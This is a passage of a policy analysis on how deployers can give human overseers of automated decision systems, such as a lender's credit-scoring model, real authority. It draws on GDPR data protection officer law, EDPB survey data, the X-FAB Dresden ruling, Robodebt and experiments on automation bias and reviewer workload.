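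Comparing override rates between systems is not much help in judging overseers' authority either. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement is. The Spanish officers disagreed with their system more than eight times as often as the Polish counsellors did. They may have had more authority, or their system may have made more mistakes that were easy to spot.

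There is some evidence about *e* for Poland. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), found that the algorithm did not meet basic methodological standards. Internal ministry documents also show that officials tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. They later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would change the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed. Those people's needs had not changed, so for each person who moved, either the old profile or the new one must have been a poor fit.

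This suggests an error rate well above 0.58%. It does not show how many errors the counsellors detected, or how many they quietly corrected by choosing different answers. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes some clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker and others who adjusted the profile, so a single national rate also hides different habits. The Polish counsellors probably did lack real authority, but the monitoring, the one-sided duty to write a justification and the reported bans are better evidence of this.

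A lender could measure *a* by comparing what its reviewers think with what they do. It would ask them to record a judgement on a sample of files before they see the score. The EDPS notes that some AI-assisted radiology already works in this order, to reduce automation bias. The lender would then show them the score and ask, in confidence, whether they still disagreed. Some would change their minds, perhaps for good reasons. If reviewers still disagreed with eighty refusals in a thousand but overrode only ten, something other than their own judgement would be keeping them from overriding the rest.

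A lender could test whether reviewers notice and override errors by adding invented applications with known mistakes to their queue. Airports similarly insert fictional threats into X-ray images and tell screeners which ones they caught and which they missed, a technique called Threat Image Projection. If a reviewer let a mistake through, the lender would still need to ask whether they had failed to see it or had been unwilling to act. The test also could not show whether managers let overrides stand, since they would have no reason to reverse a decision about an invented applicant.

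The most direct way to test whether a permission rule limits overrides is to change the rule. If the lender stops requiring the head of credit's signature at half its branches and overrides triple there, the requirement was probably suppressing them. Poland could similarly have compared offices that banned overrides with offices that allowed them, since they all used the same software.

### Advice without a veto

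The expert advisers to Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, lacked even the formal power that the Polish counsellors rarely used. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades on the basis of their schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were hit hardest. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS reports that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

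The advisers came closest to being overseers of the system. They may well have understood the system's faults better than any counsellor in a Polish employment office understood the profiling formula. But they could change the grades only if Ofqual chose to follow their advice. A veto might have prevented the outcome, but nobody can know whether they would have used it.

The law deliberately puts DPOs in a similar position by letting the lender reject their advice. The EDPB survey asked how well organisations follow their DPO's opinions. Across the participating authorities, the median share of respondents who answered "very well" was 53.86%. The average share was 60.7% where organisations answered and 47.3% where DPOs did. This 13-point gap is in the same direction as the survey's gaps on involvement and information, and the same caution applies.

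A defender of advisory roles could point out that most of the other respondents chose "good", the next answer down. Together, the two answers average about 91% for organisations and 85% for DPOs. If DPOs have that much influence without a veto, perhaps AI overseers do not need one.

There are three problems with this argument. The EDPB itself thought it would be surprising if many respondents had described their own performance as poor. The question also covered all of a DPO's opinions, including the many that management had no reason to resist, and a DPO who expects resistance may give milder advice. Most importantly, a DPO whose advice on a new system is rejected in March can raise the matter again in June, but if management overrules the overseer on the freelancer's loan, the freelancer will have lost the loan by then.

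The survey also asked whether organisations document their reasons when they do not follow the DPO's advice. The median share that always did so was only 34.59%, and another 18.23% did so most of the time. Many respondents did not know or did not wish to answer, in some cases possibly because their organisation had never rejected any advice. About half of the rest always documented their reasons. Article 38 of the GDPR does not require organisations to give reasons. If an AI rule also left written reasons to good practice, organisations would probably give them about as often.

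### What a rule would have to settle

Levitina concludes that the GDPR and the AI Act both specify too little about the quality of human oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. The table lists the questions that a rule on the power to intervene would have to settle, with one workable set of answers for the lender. The time limits are illustrative, since a hospital or a factory would need much shorter ones.

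| Question | Override of one decision | Suspension of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act? | The case reviewer assigned to the file | The system overseer, for all cases or one group of cases |
| Does it need prior approval? | No, within the lending limits that also apply to automated approvals | No, for an emergency stop of up to three working days |
| When does it take effect? | Before the lender sends its decision | At once, with staff ready to decide cases by hand |
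| Who can reverse it? | A second reviewer with no stake in the number of refusals | Top management, after hearing the overseer |
| What if nobody decides in time? | The override stands after two working days | The suspension continues |
| Who gives written reasons? | The reviewer briefly, and anyone who reverses the override in full | The overseer and top management |

Overriding and suspending need separate rules because wrongly suspending a system does far more harm than wrongly overriding one decision. Article 26(5) already requires the deployer to suspend a system that may present a risk, but a rule should name the person who can do it. It should also allow a partial stop. If the new version of the model refuses too many freelancers, the system overseer could send their applications to human staff while the model continues to score everyone else. An overseer whose only option is to stop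 all lending will usually not use it. Case reviewers should not have the power to suspend the system, but the rule could require the system overseer to respond in writing once several of them have reported the same fault.

Prior approval of overrides is harder to settle, because the lender has a fair argument for it. The lender bears the loss if a reviewer approves a bad loan, and reviewers can be careless or prejudiced. But a rule that requires approval only for overrides makes it easier to accept the system's output than to reject it, as the duty to write a justification did in Poland. If the approver also has a target for keeping costs down, the reviewer can again only make suggestions.

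Having a second reviewer avoids the conflict of interest. The EDPS describes two forms of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person checks the first person's decision. In the parallel form, both judge the case without knowing what the other has decided. This removes the influence of the first opinion but costs more. With either form, the lender should check a sample of the refusals that reviewers accepted as well as the ones they overrode, so that reviewers cannot avoid a second look by agreeing with the computer.

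The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is a useful precedent because the extra check comes before a step that could harm the person identified. A lender that requires a second signature only to overturn a refusal does the opposite, which makes mistaken refusals harder to correct than to leave in place.

Someone must still be able to reverse an overseer's decision, for example when a reviewer approves friends' applications or a system overseer stops the model over a trivial fault. But a manager whose costs are at stake could use that power as a veto, so the rule should exclude that manager and require whoever reverses the decision to look at the same file or performance data that the overseer saw.

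Whether an override stands by default matters more than the exact number of days allowed for review. A manager can defeat an override that lapses without confirmation by not responding, whereas if it stands unless somebody reverses it in time, delay favours the applicant. The lender can protect itself by withholding the loan until the two days are over. In a factory, where the overseer may have seconds to prevent an injury, the machine should stop before anyone debates the decision.

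Suspension needs more care, because a default that favours the overseer could keep a sound system out of use for weeks. But top management can end the suspension on any of the three days, and has a strong reason to meet the deadline if lending is slow. It only has to sign the decision and explain why the risk is acceptable. The explanation would also help the market surveillance authority, which the deployer must inform when it suspends a system because of a risk.

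Requiring written reasons can support or discourage an overseer, depending on who has to write them. In Poland, counsellors had to write them when they disagreed with the computer. A better rule would require little from the reviewer, perhaps a sentence such as "income irregular but stable over three years", and a fuller explanation from anyone who reverses the reviewer's decision. The lender should keep both sets of reasons and count reversals as well as overrides. If reviewers override fifty refusals in a month and a manager restores forty-five of them, either the reviewers' judgement is very poor or they lack authority, and the written reasons should help the lender tell which.

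## Instructions, conflicts of interest and access to top management

The lender could give its reviewers full power to override the scoring system and still decide most of their cases for them. The head of credit could tell the employee not to change the freelancer's refusal. A team leader could pay a bonus for clearing sixty files a day, which leaves little time to overturn a refusal. Or the lender could ask the manager who persuaded the board to buy the system to oversee it.

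The GDPR bars organisations from instructing data protection officers on how to do their tasks and from giving them other duties that create a conflict of interest. It also requires that they report directly to top management, but it does not mention performance targets.

### Instructions to DPOs

In the 2023 survey reported in the European Data Protection Board's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), 13.82% of respondents in the median country said that DPOs receive instructions on how to carry out their tasks. National figures ranged from zero to 35.3%, and eight countries were above 20%.

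Most respondents were organisations, so in the median country about one respondent in seven was telling its own regulator about an apparent breach. Some may have misread the question, since it did not ask what the instructions were about. An employer who sets the date of the DPO's annual report might have answered yes, and so might one who rewrites the DPO's opinions. But misunderstanding could also have lowered the figure, because an employer who thinks it normal to direct a DPO's work may not regard that as giving instructions.

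An employer can also put the instructions in a contract. One authority found an agreement that treated an outside DPO as a data processor, which under the GDPR is someone who handles data on another organisation's instructions. The agreement risked placing the DPO under the kind of control that Article 38 rules out. A lender that outsources its case reviews could create a similar risk by writing an expected acceptance rate into the service agreement.

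### Second jobs and the X-FAB Dresden test

The leading judgment on conflicts is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC had worked for the German company X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In June 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each made FC their DPO as well. In December 2017 they removed FC from that role with immediate effect, at the request of the data protection regulator for the state of Thuringia. They repeated the dismissal as a precaution on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

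FC sued to remain data protection officer (DPO) and won in two courts. X-FAB argued that nobody could properly hold both posts. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what counts as a conflict of interests.

The Court of Justice answered that the GDPR does not forbid second jobs, but an employer cannot give a DPO tasks that could impair their work as DPO. The DPO cannot have a role that involves "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review those choices independently. National courts must apply this test case by case, considering all relevant circumstances, including the organisation's structure and internal policies. The Court left FC's case to the Federal Labour Court, which ruled in June 2023 that the two posts are typically incompatible.

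The test concerns what the second job involves, so X-FAB did not have to show that FC had done anything wrong. An employer can therefore apply it to a job description before appointing anyone. The Court also accepted that national law may protect DPOs from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does, but not so strongly that an employer must keep a DPO whose conflict of interest prevents independent work.

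The Belgian data protection authority had already fined a company €50,000 over such a conflict in decision 18/2020 of 28 April 2020, because the company's DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The company argued that these were advisory functions. The authority held that the head of a department is responsible for how that department uses personal data, so the DPO could not check it independently. The decision suggests that heading another department can create a conflict for a DPO even if that department is a control function with no commercial aims.

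Many employers may have the same problem. In seven countries in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) survey, more than 20% of respondents said the DPO belonged to the organisation's highest management. In the median country, 17% said the DPO took part in decisions about processing personal data. About a fifth of respondents made the DPO responsible for the lawfulness of the processing, which is the organisation's own duty, and 36% had the DPO draft or carry out impact assessments. Up to 15 authorities reported likely conflicts or other risks to independence. The EDPB treats these as possible conflicts that need checking one by one, and some may be harmless, as in a firm of six people, where almost everyone belongs to top management.

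Outside DPOs can have conflicts too. Some law firms act as a client's DPO and also defend that client in court over data protection. One authority found a DPO who served both a company and the contractor that processed its data, even though the company must monitor that contractor.

In the median country, fewer than half of DPOs worked full time, so a rule against all second jobs would be unrealistic. It would probably be unrealistic for AI overseers too, because many of them will do the work alongside another job.

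The *X-FAB* test adapts fairly easily to a system overseer, who should not choose the lender's scoring model, set its cut-off or answer for the savings promised to the board. But the test is about tasks and decisions, and pay can also create a conflict. Suppose the overseer had no part in buying the model but receives a bonus that rises with the number of automated loans. They would lose money each time they suspended the system, even though they decide nothing about its purpose. A rule for AI overseers would need to mention pay and targets expressly.

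### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

Freeing reviewers from orders and second jobs does not make them neutral. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people correct an AI system that discriminates. Its main participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

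The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As loan applicants, they received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and then chose how much to return to the lender.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy in the banking task from 91.7% to 84.5%. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

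Finally, each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a fair model and 477 received them from a generic one. The interface showed how the model graded each applicant and why. The researchers told the people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make them more sceptical, and they were as likely to follow the generic model as others were to follow the fair one. Neither group followed the advice very closely. Even when the model's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, by two points, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

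The advice still changed who succeeded. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, their choices disadvantaged women instead and still disadvantaged Italians. With the fair model, men were no longer at a disadvantage, but the nationality bias remained. The professionals' stated preferences mattered equally in all three groups. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

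This result is discouraging for anyone designing oversight, because these reviewers were free to reject the system's advice and often did, but their rejections didn't prevent discrimination.

The experiment is less informative about employers because it did not include one, and nobody gave the participants orders or threatened their careers. Participants did have something like a performance target, since their pay depended on how many sums the chosen worker completed or how much the chosen borrower repaid, and they earned nothing for being fair. But everyone had the same kind of incentive, so the results cannot show what would have happened without it.

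*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, who generally put their employer's perspective before their own view of fairness. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination. Another banker, however, said that staff could depart from a suggested risk rating if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their view.

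These are the views of thirteen volunteers, and the researchers deliberately did not report how many held each one. The EDPS mentions the preference for company interests right after describing the experiment with 1,400 professionals, which makes the evidence for that preference look stronger than it is.

Separate interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) produced similar findings. The interviewees were fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Six described a conflict between fairness and profitability, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance. The sample is again small, but it suggests that people whose whole job is to check can face commercial pressure.

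A ban on instructions would not have helped the banker who thought first of the bank's profits, because nobody had told them to. The lender would have to give its reviewers a different aim, for example by stating in their job descriptions that their role is to find mistaken refusals, and by judging their work on that basis.

### Robodebt and the effect of targets

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how targets can weaken human review even when no one tells reviewers how to decide a particular case. Robodebt, which ran from 2016 to 2019, was an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments. It compared tax office income data with what people had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, and differences often led to a debt notice.

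Before Robodebt, compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, the ones with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the person to see if there was a simple explanation. If not, the officer required the employer to supply details of what it had paid. Under Robodebt, tax data became the main source, and the agency could raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed the figures.

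Staff were still formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and according to the EDPS they had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system. The EDPS says many processed notices without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

A former compliance officer gave similar evidence to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. Under the pseudonym Craig Simpson, he described a "total obsession" with key performance indicators and said that managers effectively told staff to "shut up" if they raised concerns. He is only one witness, and he held the job from May to December 2015, so he saw the beginnings of the scheme rather than its busiest years. But Centrelink is a public agency, so his account suggests that targets can produce this pressure without a profit motive.

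The Robodebt scheme was itself unlawful, so careful review of each notice could not have fixed everything, but it could have spared people debts they did not owe.

The lender's bonus for clearing sixty files a day could have the same effect. Assume that the employee works 480 minutes and needs six minutes to accept a refusal but twenty to override one, because an override requires reading bank statements and giving reasons. If *k* is the number of overrides, the day's work fits only if:

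6 × (60 − *k*) + 20 × *k* ≤ 480

This gives *k* ≤ 8.57, so the employee can make at most eight overrides a day and still earn the bonus. If ten of the sixty refusals are wrong, either two applicants are wrongly refused loans or the employee loses the bonus. The target works as a cap on overrides, although the lender may not have thought of it that way.

The lender could correct this by counting each override as 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3, ordinary files. Reviewers would then get the same credit for an hour's work whichever way they decided. Dropping the bonus for volume and assessing reviewers on a checked sample of their decisions would be better still, since even a balanced target rewards speed.

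### Which instructions a case reviewer should follow

Case reviewers, unlike DPOs, have to follow their employer's general policy, so a rule should ban orders about individual cases and quotas for overrides, rather than all instructions. Some instructions benefit applicants. Before making their choices in the Joint Research Centre experiment, German and Italian professionals tended to say that they preferred applicants of their own nationality. A firm instruction to disregard nationality would protect applicants from such preferences. The interviewees in Gaudeul and colleagues' study also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

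General criteria can be hard to distinguish from orders about individual cases, because a manager can disguise an order as a policy. Suppose the employee approves the freelancer's loan on Monday, and on Tuesday the head of credit issues a "general" rule that excludes freelance illustrators with less than three years of accounts, a description that fits the freelancer exactly. To prevent this, a new criterion should be in writing and apply only to applications that arrive after the lender issues it. It should also bind the automated system, so that the lender cannot apply a stricter standard to applicants whom a reviewer approves after the model rejects them than to applicants whom the model approves.

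The table applies this approach to some things that a manager at the lender might do.

| What the manager does | Should a rule allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requires two years of accounts from every freelancer | Yes, for later applications | It is a general lending criterion |
| Tells the employee to leave one refusal in place | No | It decides the case for the reviewer |
| Limits each reviewer to five overrides a month | No | The sixth applicant loses, however good the case |
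| Requires each reviewer to override at least 3% of refusals | No | A reviewer who finds too few mistakes has to invent some |
| Sets a daily target for files | Only if overrides earn credit for the extra time | The target otherwise limits overrides |
| Has a colleague recheck the work of a reviewer with an unusual override rate | Yes, if the sample includes accepted refusals | It tests the reviewer's judgement without fixing a number |

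Employers could still do quality control under a ban on override quotas. If one reviewer overrides 40% of refusals and the others about 4%, the lender has good reason to find out why. Managers could use override rates to decide whose files need a second look, provided that they do not require a particular rate or tie pay to override rates.

A manager who sees an obvious mistake could not order the reviewer to correct it, but could send the file to a second reviewer with no stake in the result. If the mistake really is obvious, the second reviewer should see it too.

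A reviewer may believe that the general criteria are unlawful, for instance because the rule about freelancers mostly excludes women returning to work. The reviewer should then be able to hold the affected file and refer the rule to the system overseer, who can check its effect across all applicants, rather than decide privately to ignore it.

The DPO's freedom from instructions suits the system overseer much better. The lender can decide which systems this person watches and how often they test them, but it should not tell them what to find or ask them to delay suspending a faulty model until the end of the quarter.

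### Reporting to top management

Direct access to top management should help an overseer resist pressure from lower-level managers. The EDPB survey suggests that many DPOs have this access formally but not in practice. The most common arrangement was one or two reports a year, with a median of 45.64%. About 17% of respondents said the DPO was not expected to report to top management at all, and in four countries the figure was 30% or more.

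Three authorities found DPOs who were expected to report to lower levels of management. Some organisation charts connected the DPO to top management with only a "dotted line", a common way of showing a secondary or informal relationship. The European Data Protection Board says such arrangements need further investigation to establish whether the DPO is guaranteed the chance to speak to top management when necessary.

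The GDPR does not say how often a DPO must report. One report a year might be enough for a small organisation whose use of data hardly changes, but it would be far too little for a system overseer. If an update in February makes the lender's model reject a third more freelancers, a report in December comes ten months too late. The system overseer needs to be able to contact top management at any time, as well as report regularly.

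Giving the system overseer a right to address the board without a seat on it would be safer than making them a member of top management. Membership guarantees access, but the overseer then shares responsibility for the decisions they are checking, as the DPOs in the highest management of their organisations may do.

Access also achieves little if the people at the top do not want to listen. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director in the department's compliance branch expressed reservations about Robodebt in 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal, including about the lack of testing. Other public servants told the inquiry that they had felt silenced, and some had left the public service. The Canberra Times reported that front-line workers had tried to raise the alarm and said their concerns were not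 taken seriously.

The problem extended to the head of the department. According to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, an Australian Public Service Commission taskforce found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's former secretary, had breached the code of conduct twelve times, including by creating a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems with the scheme. Direct access to her would probably not have helped a worried compliance officer much.

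The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, set up processes for "genuine and receptive" consultation with front-line staff. A rule can require an answer, although it is difficult to make anyone receptive by law. For example, a rule could give the lender's board ten working days to reply with reasons to a written warning from the system overseer, and require the lender to keep both documents. A board that intends to ignore the warning would then have to take responsibility for that decision in writing. Overseers would still need a way to contact the regulator when the board itself is the problem.

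Case reviewers should report recurring faults to the system overseer, because forty people cannot each write to the board about individual loans. The overseer's regular reports to the board should include the number of these warnings and what happened to them. The reviewers' team leader should not be able to filter the warnings, since the team leader may have set the target.

### Could the DPO or an AI officer be the overseer?

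Many deployers will look for someone already in a suitable post rather than create a new one. Two likely candidates are the DPO and the "AI officer", a title that covers very different jobs. The EFDPO distinguishes an "AI evangelist", who promotes and coordinates the use of AI, from an AI governance officer, who sets limits on it and checks that people respect them. It argues that one person should not do both jobs, because the evangelist wants rapid adoption and the governance officer has to be cautious.

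Letting the person in charge of adoption oversee the system has some advantages. They probably understand it better than anyone else at the lender, know whom to call at the provider, and have enough influence to get a fault repaired quickly. An independent overseer who has never worked with the model might miss problems that the adoption lead would spot immediately.

But each suspension would count against their own project. They would also fail an adapted version of the *X-FAB* test, because they help decide what the lender uses the model for and how. The lender can use their knowledge without giving them the role, by requiring them to answer the system overseer's questions and hand over performance data.

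The DPO is a more plausible candidate. The EFDPO points out that the DPO usually knows how the whole organisation works. It thinks most organisations cannot afford a full-time AI governance officer and may not need one. No statute forbids combining the two roles, as long as the DPO has no conflict of interests.

This is a good argument for giving the DPO an advisory role in AI governance, which is what the EFDPO has in mind. It is a weaker argument for making the DPO an overseer with the power to intervene, because a DPO who suspends the scoring model and sends all freelancers to human staff is arguably deciding how the lender processes their data. If a freelancer then complains about the new process, the complaint may go to the DPO who introduced it.

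The DPO's legal protection might not cover AI oversight either, because it applies only to the DPO's tasks, and stopping an AI system is not on the GDPR's minimum list of them. An employer could punish a DPO and claim that the punishment was only for their work as an overseer. Many DPOs also have little time even for their existing role.

A large lender should therefore appoint a separate system overseer and let the DPO advise on suspensions and review them afterwards. A small firm may have nobody else who is independent enough. It could share an outside system overseer with other firms, as several companies can already share a DPO, if the overseer is available quickly and does not sell or install the system.

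If even that is impractical, the DPO could be given only the power to stop the system for a few days while someone else decides what should replace it. This is easier to reconcile with *X-FAB* than a general power over the system, because the DPO would not be deciding why the firm scores applicants or how it will do so in future. A court might still see a conflict, so the firm should record the limits of the power in writing and have someone other than the DPO review each use of it.

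## Time, staff, training and information

A lender's reviewers need enough time to find out whether a refusal is wrong, even if they are allowed to override the scoring system and managers can't dictate their decisions. Without that time, the quickest way through the queue is to accept the system's output, and reviewers can't use their power to override it in practice.

### How staffing limits review

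A smaller lender than the one with forty reviewers might have a system that proposes 12,000 refusals a year. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 3,000 hours. A full-time employee has about 1,500 hours a year for reviews after holidays, sickness, meetings and training, so the lender needs two reviewers. A single reviewer who had to clear every file would have only 7.5 minutes for each applicant.

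*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts the condition in general terms. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the time that one review takes at the depth the institution requires, and *C* the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

With one reviewer, the left side is 3,000 hours and the right side is 1,500.

Halving the staff can reduce careful review by much more than half. Suppose that a quick look at a file takes six minutes and a full review, with bank statements, takes twenty. Quick looks at all 12,000 of the lender's files take 72,000 minutes. Two reviewers have 180,000 minutes, so they can extend about 7,700 of the quick looks into full reviews. One reviewer has 90,000 minutes and can extend only about 1,300, which is five-sixths fewer.

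The remaining reviewer has to choose which files get the extra time. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers look for warning signs in the task and the AI's draft. A heavier backlog makes them more selective about what they check, because every minute spent on one file delays the rest. This is a sensible way to handle a queue, but it doesn't help the freelancer whose mistaken refusal shows no warning signs.

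Patent offices provide real-world evidence of this effect. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid. Granting is the easy option for an examiner, just as confirming the refusal is for a loan reviewer.

Annual figures also don't show the weeks when reviewers have less time for each file. If each of the two reviewers works 43 weeks a year at 35 hours a week, and they are never away together, the lender has both of them for 34 weeks and one for 18. About 231 refusals arrive each week, so each file gets around 18 minutes when both reviewers are at work and nine when one is away, although the average for the year is 15.

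### What a regulator could read from the figures

A regulator who knows that one person reviewed 12,000 refusals in 1,500 hours can work out that the average review took no more than 7.5 minutes. If the lender's procedure calls for 15 minutes, the lender cannot have followed it. An average of 40 seconds would be almost enough on its own to show that the reviews were inadequate.

The calculation gives only an upper limit on review time. Two reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each file, but they may have spent half their day on other work, such as answering the telephone. The figures also do not show whether 15 minutes is the right amount, whether the reviewers understood the files, or whether management let their overrides stand.

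Time stamps on individual decisions would help. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) suggest in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that experts could check them for signs of inattention, but warn that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. A reviewer who confirms one refusal in ten seconds may have had an obvious case, but that would be unlikely to explain four hundred such confirmations in a row.

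Long review times don't prove that reviews are careful either. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an image-based experiment in which participants took 14 seconds on average, and the accuracy of their first answers was 2.2 percentage points lower for each additional ten seconds they took, presumably because people slow down when they are unsure. If a regulator simply required longer reviews, overseers might leave files open without reading them.

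Comparing reviewers' decisions under normal conditions with decisions made with ample time would be more informative. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes taking past cases, establishing the right answer with enough time and resources, and measuring what overseers catch under their usual load. If the lender's reviewers find nine in ten errors with an hour per file but only four in ten in the ordinary queue, the lender has a workload problem that neither headcount nor time stamps would have shown.

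### Resources and information for data protection officers

In the survey published by the European Data Protection Board, 45.82% of data protection officers (DPOs) in the median country worked full time. This may overstate the time they had for the role, because some "full-time" DPOs were probably full-time employees who also had another job. Averaged across countries, only 22.2% of DPOs and 35.4% of organisations said a full-time DPO could spend more than 90% of their working hours on the role.

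Answers about resources differed sharply between the public and private sectors. The comparison uses averages from four authorities that questioned private organisations and six that questioned public ones:

| Answer | Private sector | Public sector |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO's resources are sufficient | 91% | 66% |
| The DPO has a deputy | 56.3% | 36.4% |
| The DPO has a budget | 56.8% | 26.6% |
| The DPO manages that budget, where there is one | 53.4% | 36.3% |

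With so few authorities, differences between countries could explain part of the gap, and Austria's eleven banks are in the private group. But Belgium's authority questioned both sectors and found the same pattern, with 61.3% of public respondents calling resources insufficient, compared with 33.3% of private ones. Welfare offices and police forces are public deployers, so their AI oversight may also lack resources.

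Several authorities worried that, without a deputy, nobody does the DPO's work when the DPO is ill, on leave or has resigned. The GDPR does not require a deputy. A DPO's absence delays advice, but when a case reviewer is away, refusals either pile up or go out with less checking.

In the median country, 47.04% of DPOs with a budget managed it independently. One authority told the European Data Protection Board that a DPO without this control finds it harder to prioritise urgent work and may hesitate to criticise the organisation for fear of a retaliatory budget cut. This is plausible, because a manager who dislikes the DPO's opinion can approve less money next year, which has much the same effect as dismissal and looks like ordinary saving. But this is one authority's view of what could happen, and the survey did not compare how often DPOs with and without their own budgets criticised their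 employers.

The most common answer on training was more than 32 hours a year, given by 24.7% of respondents in the median country. Another 9.5% reported 25 to 32 hours, so most DPOs received 24 hours or less. A median of 4.3% received none. About a quarter of respondents in the median country did not list expert knowledge of data protection law as a requirement for the job, although the GDPR makes it one.

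Many DPOs also depended on colleagues remembering to tell them things. In the median country, only 22.54% of respondents said the organisation always consulted the DPO on data protection issues, and 28% said it did so between 75% and 99% of the time. The DPO always had enough information according to 41.92% of respondents, and had enough most of the time according to 44.17%. The European Data Protection Board treats the consultation figures with caution because the question did not define what counted as handling an issue. An answer of "always" could be a bad sign if the DPO was taking decisions that belong to the organisation.

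AI overseers may have an advantage over DPOs in getting information. A DPO may not hear about a new project until someone mentions it, but a lender can set up its software to send every proposed refusal to a reviewer and monthly override figures to the system overseer, so nobody has to remember to consult them. The lender still has to give them access to the records behind the score, such as bank statements. A reviewer who sees only the score is no better informed than a DPO who wasn't consulted.

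### Experiments on time pressure and attention

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of 28 pathology professionals, found that reviewers' ability to catch wrong outputs depends on more than how much time they have. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on screen. For half the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

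The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing moved to the wrong side after seeing mistaken advice. Half of these reversals happened under the countdown and half without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. The mistakes were larger under the countdown, though, with the reversed estimates off by 27.79 percentage points on average, compared with 19.42 without it. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

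Rosbach and colleagues tested only the change in reliance for significance, and their comparison of mistakes rests on 19 cases in each group. They also point out that pressure in real pathology usually comes from the volume of cases rather than a countdown. Their results suggest that hurried experts rely somewhat more on the machine, a smaller effect than one might expect.

A long run of correct outputs may harm attention more than a short deadline does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a "silent" defect that passed the available checks. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling confident, and those who caught them tended to spend longer on the task.

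Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the alertness a failure produces can wear off after a single uneventful task. The lender's reviewers might see dozens of sound refusals between two bad ones. Occasionally planting a known mistake in the queue could therefore keep them attentive as well as test them, which is how the EDPS describes the use of simulated anomalies.

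Time pressure can also make people stop checking carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment, and one said of rushed work, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done."

Good tools can shorten reviews without making them shallower. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that gave reviewers citations to the documents in cases where a court may rule against someone, often an alleged debtor, who has not responded to a lawsuit. The tool raised reviewers' accuracy by 6% and cut their time by over 25%. A similar saving at the smaller lender would reduce a 15-minute review to about 11 minutes and the annual total to 2,250 hours. The lender would still need one and a half reviewers, and it would need to check that they did not start trusting the tool as uncritically as the score.

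### What training and experience can do

Some overseers lack basic preparation. The EDPS describes a tool in the Basque Country that assesses the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions.

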